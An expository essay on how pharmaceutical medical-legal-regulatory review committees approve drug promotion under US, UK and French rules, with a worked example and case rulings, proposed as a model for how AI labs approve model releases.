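# Pharmaceutical Promotional Review Committees as a Model for Approving AI Deployments

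## Promotional review committees and the rules they apply

A promotional review committee decides whether a drug company can use an advertisement, brochure, website or sales presentation for a prescription drug. Its core members come from the company's medical, legal and regulatory departments, and people in the industry often call the process MLR review. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before a company can sell it, but generally does not approve the advertising, so the committee's approval is usually the last one a piece needs. AI labs are comparable in that they also decide internally whether a new model is ready for release. However, the committee judges claims about a drug that the FDA has already approved, while the lab judges the product itself.

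### Who sits on the committee, and why companies have one

*Time to Review Your Promotional Review?*, a guide to US practice by Dankiewicz of Acorda Therapeutics, describes the usual members of a review committee. The medical reviewer, who typically holds an MD, PharmD or PhD, checks the science. The legal reviewer is a lawyer who checks for possible violations of laws on matters such as kickbacks and copyright. The regulatory reviewer knows the FDA's promotion rules and represents the company in dealings with the agency. Marketers and their advertising agencies write the material and bring it to the committee. Most teams also have an administrator who runs the meetings and a proofreader who checks that the requested changes were made. Reviewers do this work full-time or alongside another job, depending on how many drugs they cover.

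The committee once reviewed mostly mailings, slide decks and the "detail aids" that sales representatives show to doctors, but it now also reviews websites, videos, emails and social media. According to *Promotional Review Best Practices*, a question-and-answer guide from the law firm Manatt, a separate committee typically reviews press releases, even though a release that makes promotional claims counts as promotion.

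The two guides differ on whether marketers belong on the committee. Dankiewicz lists them as the people who submit material to it, while Manatt includes them as members and describes the friction that results. They agree on the goal, which Manatt gives as "optimizing commercial success while keeping the company safe". Reviewers are therefore meant both to stop unlawful material and to help the marketing team find a lawful way to say what it wants. Both guides come from people who work on such committees or advise them, so they are better evidence of what a committee is meant to do than of how often it succeeds.

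The federal rules described below don't require companies to have a review committee. Companies have them because they are responsible for every promotional piece from the day they first use it, usually before anyone outside the company has checked it. If the FDA objects, the company may have to pull a campaign. Dankiewicz notes that if the Justice Department or the health department's inspector general gets involved, the company can face a large fine or a corporate integrity agreement, a multiyear contract under which it accepts compliance duties and outside review.

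### Approved labelling and misbranding

Reviewers start from the approved labelling, also known as the prescribing information or package insert, which states what a drug is for, how to use it and what its risks are. The manufacturer drafts it, and the FDA reviews and approves it as part of the application to market the drug. The agency sets out the legal position in its guidance for companies, *Presenting Risk Information in Prescription Drug and Medical Device Promotion* (2009).

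In US law, "labelling" covers much more than that text. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that printed matter can be labelling even if it is not physically attached to the product, provided it supplements or explains the product. Brochures, calendars, price lists and sound recordings can therefore all be "promotional labelling". Magazine, television and radio advertisements fall under a parallel set of rules. The main practical difference for a company is that promotional labelling must come with the full prescribing information, according to FDA training slides, while an advertisement needs only a "brief summary" of side effects, contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug) and effectiveness.

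Broadcast advertisements must also include a "major statement" of the most important risks, plus either the brief summary or "adequate provision" for viewers to get the approved labelling some other way. The FDA plans to remove the adequate provision option. Specialists interviewed for *Experts*, a Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) news story, think that could amount to a ban on broadcast drug advertising because of the cost of airing a drug's whole safety profile.

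The offence behind most of these rules is misbranding. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 352. Misbranded drugs and devices*, a drug is misbranded if its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular". An equivalent provision covers prescription drug advertising. A piece is also misleading if it omits material facts, including facts about what may happen to someone who uses the drug as the piece suggests. The legal defect attaches to the drug as well as the brochure, so one misleading claim can make a drug misbranded and unlawful for the company to sell, even if the FDA approved it and the factory made it correctly.

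### Fair balance and net impression

Promotion must present a drug's risks as well as its benefits, a requirement known as fair balance. The FDA considers the requirement met when a company treats both with comparable thoroughness throughout the piece. The regulations list twenty kinds of advertising claim that fail this test or otherwise mislead, such as a suggestion that a drug is safer than the evidence shows, and thirteen more that may do so. Layout also affects balance. The FDA illustrates this in *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* by printing the words "Benefits" and "Disadvantages" in the same type size but with different colour and contrast. It explains that the two are not comparable because a reader will notice the first far more easily.

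Some breaches are much cruder. The FDA recently sent a letter to Arcutis Biotherapeutics over a promotional segment on *Good Morning America*. The gymnast Simone Biles, a company spokesperson, talked about using the drug Zoryve and its benefits but did not mention its risks, according to RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*. In 2009 the FDA said that leaving out or playing down risks was the violation it cited most often in its letters on promotion. It also cited a survey it published in 2004, in which 72 percent of physicians believed that patients learned little or nothing from consumer advertisements about who should not take the drug.

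The FDA cautions that listing side effects absent from the approved labelling may draw attention away from the most serious ones, so adding warnings does not always make a promotional piece fairer. Reviewers therefore check the piece's account of risk against the approved labelling and do not have to work out from scratch how dangerous the drug is.

Net impression, which is what an audience takes from a whole piece, is harder to check because a piece can mislead even if each sentence in it is accurate. The FDA gives the example of a television advertisement for a cholesterol drug. A voice correctly reads out the major side effects and contraindications while loud, cheerful music plays and the screen cuts quickly between comforting pictures of patients. A reviewer who checked only the script would find nothing wrong. Disclaimers are also a weak defence. In November 2025 the agency objected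 to a video for the tumour drug Turalio, in which before-and-after images of a patient gardening suggested that everyone treated would get their old life back. The video said that outcomes may vary, but the FDA found that this did not correct the misleading impression, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's summary of that year's letters.

Net impression leaves room for judgement, and the FDA has never fully defined it. The 2009 guidance is non-binding, and the agency's index of rules, *OPDP Regulatory Information*, still lists it as a draft. Enforcement has nevertheless become more active. In Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* (June 2026), Alan Minsk, Laura LaBrie and Grace Gluck argue that the FDA now looks more closely at what consumers take away from music, pacing and storytelling. They add that the legal standard has not changed.

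### Off-label promotion

A drug's approved uses are its "indications". Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, and often do, but a company may not market it for those uses. Such marketing is called off-label promotion. The statute has no separate offence of that name, and the government generally pursues it as misbranding.

A company can promote an unapproved use without naming it. In December 2025 the FDA objected to a television advertisement for the schizophrenia drug Cobenfy that addressed viewers who "still have symptoms". Covington & Burling report that the agency took this to imply that the drug works in patients whom other treatments have failed, which nobody had demonstrated. The law firm AGG's *(In)Box Full of Letters*, a note on a letter about marketing emails to health professionals, also lists implied off-label use among the risks.

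Companies may make some claims that are not in the approved labelling, as long as they are consistent with it, and the FDA has published a three-factor test for deciding which claims qualify. In January 2025, it also issued final guidance on how companies may send doctors scientific information about unapproved uses. A review committee therefore spends part of its time on claims that are neither clearly in the labelling nor clearly outside it.

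### Form 2253 and the absence of advance approval

The federal regulation *§ 314.81 Other postmarketing reports* (eCFR) requires a company to send the FDA a copy of each promotional piece "at the time of initial dissemination" or first publication, with a completed Form FDA-2253 and the drug's current approved labelling. The agency may therefore receive an advertisement on the same day as the public.

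The FDA requires advance approval of promotional material only in rare instances, for example as part of a compliance action against a company. The rules are stricter for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence that a drug is likely to help. According to FDA's *Submitting Biologics Advertising Promotional Labeling*, while the FDA is still reviewing such a drug, the company must submit the material it plans to use in the first 120 days on the market. After those 120 days, it must submit each piece at least 30 days before use. Early submission gives the FDA time to object before the company uses the material, but the company does not need the FDA's consent to use it.

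Any company can ask the FDA for an opinion on draft promotional material. For the main materials introducing a new drug, the FDA first takes five business days to check that the submission is complete and then aims to answer within 45 calendar days, not counting time spent consulting other experts in the agency. A draft press release that draws only on the prescribing information generally takes two working days. Waiting for the FDA's opinion uses up launch time, and companies are free to disregard it. In 2022 the FDA commented on how Taiho Oncology presented the results for its cancer drug Lytgobi. In March 2025 the agency objected to similar claims on the drug's website, Covington & Burling reports.

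### The Office of Prescription Drug Promotion and its letters

The Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP), part of the FDA's drug centre, receives the Form 2253 filings, comments on drafts and writes to companies whose material it considers unlawful. The FDA's centres for biological products and medical devices have their own staff to review promotion.

OPDP sends two main kinds of letter. An untitled letter alleges a violation that falls below what the agency calls the threshold of regulatory significance, and asks the company to correct it. A warning letter is for more serious cases. It sets a deadline for correction and warns that failure to correct the violation promptly may lead to enforcement action. The FDA posts both kinds on its website. Neither letter imposes a fine, and the agency generally has no legal duty to send one before taking other action against a company. A warning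 letter does not always settle the matter. Sprout Pharmaceuticals received one in 2025 over its promotion of the drug Addyi, nearly five years after another about material that the FDA considered similar.

FDA used to send few letters about drug promotion. Its public list, *Untitled Letters*, shows between two and seven a year from 2018 through 2024. *2021 Year in Review*, from the law firm Faegre Drinker, gives a combined total of six untitled and warning letters in each of 2020 and 2021. In the third quarter of 2025, the drug centre sent more than 50 untitled letters and more than 50 warning letters, most of them after a September 9 presidential memorandum on drug advertising to consumers. The centre's director signed the letters for drugs, which an OPDP official would previously have signed. In the fourth quarter, OPDP posted four untitled letters and no warning letters, according to Covington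 & Burling.

The law had not changed that summer, and drug advertising probably had not suddenly become ten times worse. The number of letters evidently depends heavily on how closely the FDA is looking. This makes review committees harder to judge, since a year with few letters could mean that the committees did their job or that the FDA did little monitoring.

### Why compare this with AI

AI labs are in a similar position when they finish a model. They decide largely for themselves whether it is ready for public release and for internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own staff and systems. In both industries, a company that stands to profit from approval has to appoint reviewers who can refuse it, and then has to listen to them. But the drug company's reviewers start after the FDA has weighed the drug's benefits against its risks and agreed the text that describes them, so they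 can check each claim in a brochure against that text. A lab's reviewers have no equivalent starting point, and must establish what the model can do, how dangerous that is and whether the safeguards are good enough. If a drug company approves a misleading advertisement, it can withdraw it and the FDA's judgement of the drug still stands, whereas a lab that wrongly clears a model has misjudged the product itself.

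Nobody appears to have proposed the promotional review committee as a model for AI labs, so there is no research on the comparison or trial of it to report, and the case for it has to rest on how the committees work in the drug industry. People who look to drug regulation for ideas about AI usually have in mind the FDA's approval of the drug itself, which the committee treats as settled. The rules most likely to be worth borrowing cover whose agreement a release needs, who signs for it, and what happens when a senior executive wants to go ahead without that agreement. A lab could adopt these rules without an equivalent of the approved label, but its reviewers would still need some other standard to judge the model by.

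## How a piece of drug promotion is reviewed, step by step

Suppose the FDA has approved Drug A to prevent another heart attack in adults who have already had one. In the trial behind the approval, 1,000 patients took Drug A for three years and 1,000 took a placebo. In the placebo group, 6% of patients had another heart attack, compared with 4% in the Drug A group. The marketing team wants to run a magazine advertisement aimed at patients, with the headline "Drug A cuts events by a third".

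The arithmetic is correct, since going from 6% to 4% removes a third of the heart attacks. The headline would be just as correct if the rate fell from 0.6% to 0.4%, so readers can't tell from it which reduction the drug achieved.

### Concept and submission

Ideally, marketers talk to the reviewers before design work starts. Dankiewicz recommends this for complicated pieces such as videos, so that reviewers can object to an idea before the company has paid an agency to produce it. For an ordinary advertisement, much of the early work goes into the core claims document, which lists the company's claims for a drug and the references that support each one. Manatt advises committees to agree on these claims at the start, along with standard wording for recurring topics, so that they don't have the same argument at every meeting.

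If Drug A's core claims document had an agreed sentence about the trial, the copywriter could paste it in and the reviewers would have much less to do. But the document needs constant upkeep, and any mistake in it gets copied into every piece that uses that wording. In this example, the drug is new and nobody has agreed on a sentence yet, so marketing has written its own.

The marketer in charge of the piece then submits it through an electronic system that tracks and stores all the company's promotional material. Dankiewicz suggests a checklist for submission: the piece has an item code and date, someone has checked its spelling, grammar and format, and its references are annotated and accessible. Annotating a reference means marking the passage that supports each claim. For Drug A, the annotation would point to the table in the trial report that gives the 6% and the 4%. Without the annotation,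 a doctor reviewing the piece might spend half an hour looking for that table.

### Sorting material by risk

Some companies sort material by risk so that reviewers can focus on the pieces most likely to cause trouble. In pharmaphorum's *Accelerating the medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review leveraging AI*, Smita Kurne, a physician at Tata Consultancy, describes a scheme for local versions of material that the company has already approved globally. If software finds no substantive changes or localisation errors in a local version, it is approved without manual review. An adapted version gets at least an abbreviated review, guided by a score of how similar it is to the approved original, and riskier or newly written material can get a full review. Veeva, which sells software for managing promotional material, also promotes review tiers and similarity scores.

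The Drug A advertisement makes a new claim to the public, so it should get a full review. A later version that differs only in page size could get a shorter one.

Similarity scores can miss small changes in wording that greatly change the meaning. pharmaphorum's *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR* warns that one adjective can overstate a benefit, and that rewording can turn a limited comparison into an absolute claim. If someone deleted "in adults who have already had a heart attack" from an approved Drug A advertisement, nearly all of the text would stay the same, but the company would be promoting the drug to people for whom the FDA has not approved it. A company that sorts material by similarity therefore needs a rule that a person reviews any change to a claim, a patient group or a risk statement, however small.

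### What each reviewer checks

Manatt recommends that reviewers send their comments before the live meeting, so that each can see the others' views. A lot of the work happens before the meeting. DeLuca, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Medical Information Services Beyond the Unsolicited Requests*, surveyed 35 US drug companies about their medical information departments. These departments answer questions from doctors and patients and often supply the medical reviewer. The median time spent was about 16 hours a week reading material before meetings and 6 hours in the meetings. Only about half of the departments took part in promotional review, so these medians probably rest on fewer than twenty companies.

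**The medical reviewer** compares the piece with the studies behind it. According to Manatt, the reviewer checks that the references are well-controlled clinical studies, that the piece reports their results correctly, and that it doesn't present laboratory findings as evidence of effects in patients. For Drug A, the reviewer would first ask what "event" means, because the trial counted heart attacks but a patient might think of strokes or deaths. The reviewer would also ask how long the trial lasted and whether heart attacks were the main outcome it was designed to measure.

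Reviewers also check whether the difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 patients in each group, the trial recorded 60 heart attacks on placebo and 40 on the drug. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large would turn up about 4% of the time, which is just under the usual 5% threshold. With 500 patients in each group and the same heart attack rates, the probability would be about 15%, and the headline would have no sound basis. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry's code of practice (ABPI, 2024) requires a statistical appraisal before any statistics go into a piece, because companies have based claims on published papers with faulty arithmetic or methods.

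**The regulatory reviewer** compares the piece with the approved labelling, the FDA's rules and guidance, and the agency's recent letters to other companies. The headline omits who the drug is for, so it could suggest that Drug A prevents heart attacks in anyone, which would be off-label promotion. It also omits the drug's risks. If the approved labelling warns of serious bleeding, the advertisement has to present that warning with prominence comparable to that of the benefit claim.

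The regulatory reviewer would also want the percentages. FDA's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023) recommends that companies give the result for the control group as well as for the drug, and that they put the absolute figures right beside any relative figure such as "a third". It cites research in which consumers found relative figures harder to understand and sometimes viewed the drug more favourably because of them. One of its examples is similar to Drug A. A company wants to advertise a 50% reduction in strokes when 1% of treated patients and 2% of the control group have one.

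This guidance is non-binding and covers only material for consumers. The ABPI code is stricter, since companies must never mention relative risk without absolute risk, whoever the audience is. It also says that claims should generally be accurate without the help of footnotes, so a UK company couldn't keep the headline and put the percentages in small print at the bottom. (It couldn't run this particular advertisement at all, because the UK bans advertising prescription drugs to the public.)

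**The legal reviewer** checks the piece against other laws and the company's own policies, and looks for anything that could get the company sued. Manatt singles out comparisons as a common problem, because they need solid data from trials that tested the two products against each other. A lawyer would ask what "by a third" is compared with, because some readers will assume it means other heart drugs, and the company has only tested Drug A against a placebo. The lawyer would also check that the company has the right to use the photograph. If the advertisement offered help with the cost of the drug, the lawyer would check the offer against the Anti-Kickback Statute, which bars companies from offering anything of value to get people to prescribe or order products that federal health programmes pay for.

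The three jobs overlap. Both the legal and the regulatory reviewer check that a piece is on label and not misleading, and all three reviewers look at the images. It is less clear who is mainly responsible for net impression. *Medical promotional review* (Gottlieb and Overton, 2024) gives the medical reviewer a duty to judge it, while Manatt's description of the medical role mostly covers data, references and images.

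### The meeting and the final text

At the meeting, the committee discusses the comments and tries to agree on wording. Manatt suggests letting marketing decide which issues to discuss first, and asks reviewers to propose alternatives instead of just refusing. It also says that members can comment outside their own field but should choose their moments and avoid slowing the business team down. This advice probably shortens meetings, but it may also discourage a lawyer from saying that a photograph of a smiling marathon runner may overstate the benefit of a drug that helps two patients in a hundred. If the members can't agree, the question usually goes to a senior executive.

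For Drug A, the committee might settle on this text:

> In a three-year trial in adults who had already had a heart attack, 4% of those who took Drug A had another one, compared with 6% of those who took a placebo. That is a 33% lower risk. Drug A can cause serious bleeding.

The rest of the required risk information would follow, in type as noticeable as that of the benefit claim. The piece still includes marketing's one-third figure, but readers can now also see that about 50 people would need to take the drug for three years to prevent one heart attack.

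The advertising agency then revises the piece, and the proofreader checks that it has made every change the committee asked for. Dankiewicz notes that this often saves the committee another review. But the medical, legal and regulatory reviewers may then never see the finished version. For example, the agency's edits could push the bleeding warning to the foot of the page, and a proofreader working from a list of requested changes might not see that as a problem.

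The ABPI code requires a qualified person to certify the final form of the material, after which nobody may amend it. The signatory can't be the person responsible for drawing up the material. They certify that they believe it follows the rules, is not inconsistent with the drug's approved product information and presents the facts fairly and truthfully. If the company certifies an electronic version of something it will print, someone must also examine and sign the printed copy before anyone uses it. Website content can appear in many combinations. The company doesn't have to certify every combination, but it must consider the context in which each part will appear.

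### Filing, expiry and withdrawal

In the US, the regulatory reviewer sends the approved piece to the FDA with Form 2253 when the company first uses it. The filing is electronic and, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA Provides Updates to Promotional Materials Submission Guidance*, goes into a set section of the standard format used for drug applications. The regulatory reviewer also advises the committee on whether to ask for the FDA's comments before using the piece. The FDA's *Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) Metrics* warns that some recent reviews of launch materials have taken longer than the agency's 45-day target, and encourages companies to allow extra time.

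Approval also expires, so UK companies must recertify any material still in use at least every two years. They must keep the certificate for at least three years after the last use, along with the certified material and a record of who received it, how, and from what date.

The US rules described so far have no equivalent two-year limit, but a change to the approved labelling can make a piece out of date immediately. Manatt makes the regulatory reviewer responsible for telling the committee about such changes. Suppose the FDA adds a warning about liver damage to Drug A's labelling eighteen months after launch. Every advertisement, brochure and web page with the old risk text now leaves out a serious risk. The company has to find and withdraw them all and put corrected versions through review. A good central archive makes this manageable, although brochures already given to sales representatives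 are still harder to withdraw than web pages.

### The errors this process is built to find

In a survey with 86 responses, Veeva (2025) asked people who work on promotional content which problems they most often spend time correcting during review. The most common answer was unsupported claims or missing references. The list also included errors in labelling and annotation. Veeva sells software to fix these problems, but the top answer is plausible because review is designed to catch unsupported claims and missing references.

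In most of the steps above, someone checks the piece against another document. The medical reviewer checks a claim against a study, the regulatory reviewer checks the risk text against the approved labelling, and the proofreader checks the new version against a list of changes. A careful person with the right document will usually find a wrong number or a missing warning.

Other violations depend more on judgement. *The United States Food and Drug Administration and Prescription Drug Promotion*, a short explainer, lists overstated benefits and played-down risks as violations, along with unsupported claims and misrepresented data. A piece can overstate a benefit through its pictures or layout, and reviewers have no document that defines how much optimism is too much. Companies also seem to do less to check patients' understanding. Only 6 of the 15 companies that answered DeLuca and colleagues'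 question on this said they check whether promotional material for patients is easy enough to follow.

### Volume and turnaround times

The best figure for the volume of promotion is old. FDA (2017) estimated from 2015 data that about 407 firms put out 104,358 advertisements and promotional pieces a year, an average of 256 per firm, or about five a week. The estimate includes promotion for animal drugs, and large companies must produce far more than the average.

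More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell review services or software. In Klick Health's *65 Percent of Pharma Marketers Distrust AI for Creating Regulatory Compliance Submissions*, a survey of 40 people in the US from July to October 2025, 37.5 percent said their companies review more than 100 pieces a quarter, and 15 percent said fewer than 25. IQVIA's *Medical Legal and Regulatory (MLR) Review*, an advertisement for outsourced review, cites 8,000 pieces a month across its clients.

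The volume of promotional material is probably growing quickly. *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR* cites 2025 benchmarks showing that US companies produced 29% more of it than a year earlier, and that sales teams rarely or never use 77% of what the committees approve. The article describes the benchmarks as the industry's own, but they may come from a vendor, because Veeva (2025) had published a very similar figure for unused material, nearly 80%, in a press release that May. If the 77% figure is roughly right, reviewers spend much of their time on material that hardly anyone sees, and the easiest way to relieve them would be to submit less of it.

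Estimates of how long review takes vary so much that they aren't very useful:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Events' *Break the approval bottleneck with AI accelerated content activation* | About 15 days | Getting one piece to customers |
| Filestage's *4 best practices to optimize the pharmaceutical promotional review process* | Up to 40 days | Review and approval |
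| Salesforce's *From Static Content to Living Compliance* | 50–60 days | The average promotional review cycle |

Filestage and Salesforce both sell software meant to speed up the process, so they benefit from a long estimate. The 15-day figure comes from William McCully, a speaker at a Reuters conference, who said that half of the time goes to review and half to re-editing. The three sources may also be using different start and end points. Good figures for the number of review rounds are even scarcer, although McCully's split suggests that sending pieces back for changes takes about as much time as reading them.

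Many companies may not have good figures either. Of the 15 that answered DeLuca and colleagues' question about staffing, 11 had no benchmark for how many people they need for promotional review. The evidence on workload is a little better. Gottlieb and Overton, whose employer sells review services, had 42 replies from 556 companies. About a third of the reviewers who also had another job spent at least a quarter of their week on promotional review. Only 62% of respondents said their company gave medical reviewers formal training, and 69% said existing staff had to cover the extra work of a product launch, when deadlines are tightest.

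### AI-assisted review in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, most companies were still trying AI out. Of Klick Health's 40 respondents, 22 said their organisation was exploring AI for review, ten said it was running a pilot, two reported partial deployment and one reported full deployment. Half trusted AI to review material, but 65 percent did not trust it to prepare submissions for regulators. The most common worry among respondents was that AI would make things up. Respondents were more positive in Veeva's *A snapshot of expectations and attitudes about AI*, which is based on surveys inside ten drug companies. Over half of them had no concerns about using AI in review. Klick and Veeva both sell review tools, and Klick advertises its tool as more transparent than its rivals. Adoption has probably risen since these surveys, but it is unclear by how much.

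The tools mostly check a piece before the committee sees it. In December 2025 Veeva released one that scans material against a company's editorial, brand and compliance rules. Veeva's list of uses for AI in review includes finding missing annotations, expired content and other companies' trademarks. These tasks again involve comparing a piece with a document or a rule, which software should be good at. For Drug A, a tool could easily flag the missing risk information and the relative figure given without absolute ones. A current language model would probably also flag "events" as undefined.

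There is little independent evidence of how reliably AI does this on real drug promotion. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (2026) describes a system that uses reasoning models to check marketing text against compliance requirements, with promising results. But the system was tested on synthetic data and on marketing content in general, and people still had to supply the list of requirements. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a less favorable example from Jason Cober, who spent eight years at the FDA's promotion office and now works for a consultancy. Cober told a conference in March 2026 that he had found AI useful for spotting trends across 84 untitled letters, but when he gave a warning letter to ChatGPT and Claude, neither picked up that the FDA had underlined some of the text for emphasis. This is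 one anecdote, and the underlining may have disappeared when the programs converted the file to plain text. It is still a reason for caution, because type size and placement can decide whether a piece of drug promotion is lawful.

Cober also said that the FDA had issued no guidance on using AI in drug promotion. In the UK, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which administers the ABPI code, has published a short statement. PMCPA (2025) allows companies to use AI to support their reviews under the existing rules, but says that AI alone cannot meet the requirement for a nominated signatory to certify the final version.

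AI is also adding to the reviewers' work. Holah (2026), in *From automation to oversight*, writes that drug companies can now produce many versions of the same message for different groups of doctors. Holah runs IQVIA's review business, but Virginia Foley, a compliance consultant who spoke alongside Cober, made a similar complaint: "We are drowning in ads". She added that regulatory budgets were not growing to match. In the UK, a person still has to certify each version, however quickly AI tools write and check it.

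## Who has the final say on approval

Suppose the reviewers of Drug A can't agree on a brochure for doctors. Marketing wants to keep the headline "Drug A cuts events by a third", the medical reviewer would accept it with the percentages underneath, and the lawyer wants it removed. In a US company, a senior executive would usually decide. In the UK, a named doctor or pharmacist would have to certify the brochure before it could go out. In France, the company would need permission from the national medicines agency. A UK or French company can also run a committee alongside these requirements.

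### Agreement in committee, with disputes going to management

US committees commonly work by consensus, so the medical, legal and regulatory reviewers must all agree before a piece goes out. Some material needs only one of them. Whittlesley (2020), in *Regulatory and Legal Roles in Promotional Review Committee Meetings*, suggests that a regulatory reviewer might be the only reviewer of a resized version of an approved advertisement, and a lawyer the only reviewer of sales training materials. The sole reviewer should still refer any question that belongs to the other discipline.

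When a committee decides by consensus, each function can veto a piece within the committee. Federal rules don't require a committee, however, so the company's own procedures determine how much that veto counts. Manatt advises every committee to have written procedures for handling disagreements, and recommends taking an impasse to a senior decision maker "to make the final call", with no exception for legal or medical objections. Whoever writes the procedures therefore decides whether an executive may approve a piece over the lawyer's refusal. An AI lab that copied the arrangement would have to make the same choice.

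The choice of executive matters a great deal, because one who has to meet a sales target for Drug A isn't neutral about its headline. Manatt describes the decision maker as a neutral party, but when two companies promote a drug together and can't agree, it recommends going to a "senior business executive".

Manatt also recommends that the committee present the opportunities and risks objectively, without asking the executive to pick a side. This is sensible advice for keeping the peace, but it can lead the executive to ask whether a headline is worth the risk instead of whether it is misleading. The FDA sent so few letters before 2025 that an executive who weighed the extra sales against the chance of receiving one would often have approved the headline even if it was misleading.

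Public examples of executives overriding a promotional reviewer are hard to find, probably because companies have no reason to publish them. A reviewer may also give way before the dispute gets that far. Manatt's *Promotional Review Best Practices 8 Key Questions* advises members to learn the line between helpful feedback and "interfering with meeting the team's objectives". But a lawyer's job sometimes requires that interference, such as refusing a headline that marketing badly wants.

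If the committee approves something unlawful, the company is liable, and Manatt notes that the penalties can be criminal as well as civil. Responsibility within the company can be much harder to assign. Suppose the Drug A brochure shows a grandfather finishing a marathon. The doctor checks the trial figures, the regulatory reviewer checks the bleeding warning, the lawyer checks the licence for the photograph, and all three approve. If the FDA later objects that the picture exaggerates the benefit, each of them can truthfully say they did their part. Three reviewers should catch more errors than one, but only if at least one of them thinks the error is their responsibility.

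An electronic review system can keep every draft and comment, so an investigator could see that the committee's lawyer objected and an executive went ahead anyway. But Manatt lets each company specify in its procedures what the system stores. The FDA wouldn't learn about the dispute from the company's Form 2253 filing.

### Certification by a named signatory

Under the UK's ABPI code, one person must sign material before it can be released. The 2024 edition is still current, and PMCPA, which administers the code, expects the main work on the next update to take place in 2027.

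The signatory certifies their belief that the final form follows the rules, is "not inconsistent with" the drug's marketing authorisation (the UK equivalent of FDA approval) and is "a fair and truthful presentation of the facts about the medicine". The last condition applies to the picture of the marathon runner. A signatory can't leave the picture to a colleague, because their certificate covers the whole piece.

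The signatory must be a doctor or pharmacist registered in the UK, or a dentist if the product is only for dental use. Signatories need detailed, current knowledge of the code. When choosing them, a company should also consider their product knowledge, experience, length of service and seniority. The company must give their names and qualifications in advance to PMCPA and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's drug regulator.

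Two companies that promote a drug together may share one signatory if they agree beforehand and notify both bodies. PMCPA (2019) found breaches by partners that hadn't given notice. It also ruled against material that a doctor or pharmacist had signed for one company and a commercial employee had signed for the other.

The requirements are lighter for material that isn't promotional:

| Material or activity | What the code requires |
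|---|---|
| Promotional material | A certificate covering all three conditions |
| Patient education, patient support items, protocols for non-interventional studies | A certificate of compliance with the code |
| Meetings that involve travel outside the UK | A certificate, which someone other than a doctor or pharmacist may sign |
| Support for a speaker at an overseas meeting, with no other company involvement | No certificate |
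| Press releases, corporate advertising, market research material | Examination by a signatory or another qualified person, but no certificate |

A signatory can veto the Drug A brochure by refusing to certify it. The chief executive can't sign instead unless they are also a qualified signatory. But the code requires only one signature, and its certification clause has no rule about what follows a refusal, so a manager could take the brochure to a second signatory. The company also nominates the signatories. To make the veto firmer, a lab or drug company could require the second signatory to see the first one's reasons for refusing.

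The company remains liable whoever signs, and the signatory's name mainly helps an investigator know whom to ask. Under the code, companies answer for the acts and omissions of their staff and contractors, even when those people ignored instructions. The managing director or chief executive is presumed to be responsible for compliance unless the company has made other formal arrangements.

The company has to keep the certificate with the exact material, and the MHRA can ask for details of an advertisement without any time limit. These records are better evidence of what the company approved than a folder of drafts, but they show less about why, because the certificate doesn't have to mention the signatory's doubts or any advice they rejected.

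Certifying the final form matters because errors can return after being fixed. PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3240/8/19 Voluntary admission from Colonis* describes a letter that promoted a melatonin solution but carried the prescribing information for melatonin tablets. The solution contains sorbitol, which people with hereditary fructose intolerance should not take, while the tablet text warned about lactose. Colonis had corrected the error in an early round of review, but the wrong text came back and went unnoticed at both the company's final print sign-off and the printer's own check.

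### What the signatory missed in the Organon case

The obvious weakness of the UK system is that it relies heavily on one person's understanding of the rules. PMCPA's *CASE/0549/04/25 Complainant v Organon* (2026) is an example. Organon, which makes the contraceptive implant Nexplanon, sponsored sessions at two training webinars for health professionals in May and June 2023, using slides titled "Effective Contraceptive Counselling". Its staff had decided that the sessions would be non-promotional, and a medical signatory working on contract certified the slides on that basis.

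The signatory could review the finished slides. One slide contained the Nexplanon brand name six times, along with what the drug is for. Another had a chart of unintended pregnancy rates by type of contraceptive, with the implant lowest. A third had screenshots of an Organon-funded website and a link to it. The PMCPA's panel thought the slides were plainly promotional.

So the signatory saw everything the panel later relied on, but put the slides in the wrong category. They signed a "Non-Promotional Material Certificate", which used the shorter statement covering only compliance with the code. Nobody had certified that the slides were consistent with the marketing authorisation, or that they were fair and truthful. In two other cases about the same slides, the panel had already found that the slides lacked information required in promotional material.

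Organon argued that it had met the certification rule because a medical signatory had certified the slides in their final form. The panel ruled that this certification did not meet the code's requirements, because the signatory had approved the slides without considering the rules for promotion. The panel found no breach of the code's more serious clause on discrediting the industry. It ruled in March 2026, nearly three years after the webinars, on a complaint from someone who identified themselves as a health professional.

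A committee might have done better, since a regulatory reviewer might have asked why a non-promotional talk needed the brand name six times. But Organon blamed its own employees as well as the signatory for misunderstanding how broadly the code defines promotion, and adding reviewers doesn't help much if they share that misunderstanding. The certificate made the mistake easy to prove, because its title showed what the signatory thought they were approving.

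Organon had offered a similar explanation in PMCPA's *CASE/0245/07/24 Complainant v Organon* (2025), which concerned a 2021 online meeting about the implant. Organon was then separating from its former parent, MSD, and said its contract signatories had not sufficiently understood its training programme. The panel did not accept restructuring as a justification. This seems right, because the company picked the signatories and could have made sure they understood the programme before they certified anything.

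### Clearance by a regulator

In France, a company needs a permit, called a visa, before it advertises a drug to health professionals or the public. The medicines agency, ANSM, sets out the procedure in *Modalités de contrôle de la publicité pour les médicaments*. ANSM refuses a visa if the advertisement doesn't meet the legal criteria. Each application or renewal costs €510, and a visa lasts two years. Advertising to the public is mostly limited to non-prescription drugs that the health insurance system doesn't reimburse, plus certain vaccines and products for quitting smoking.

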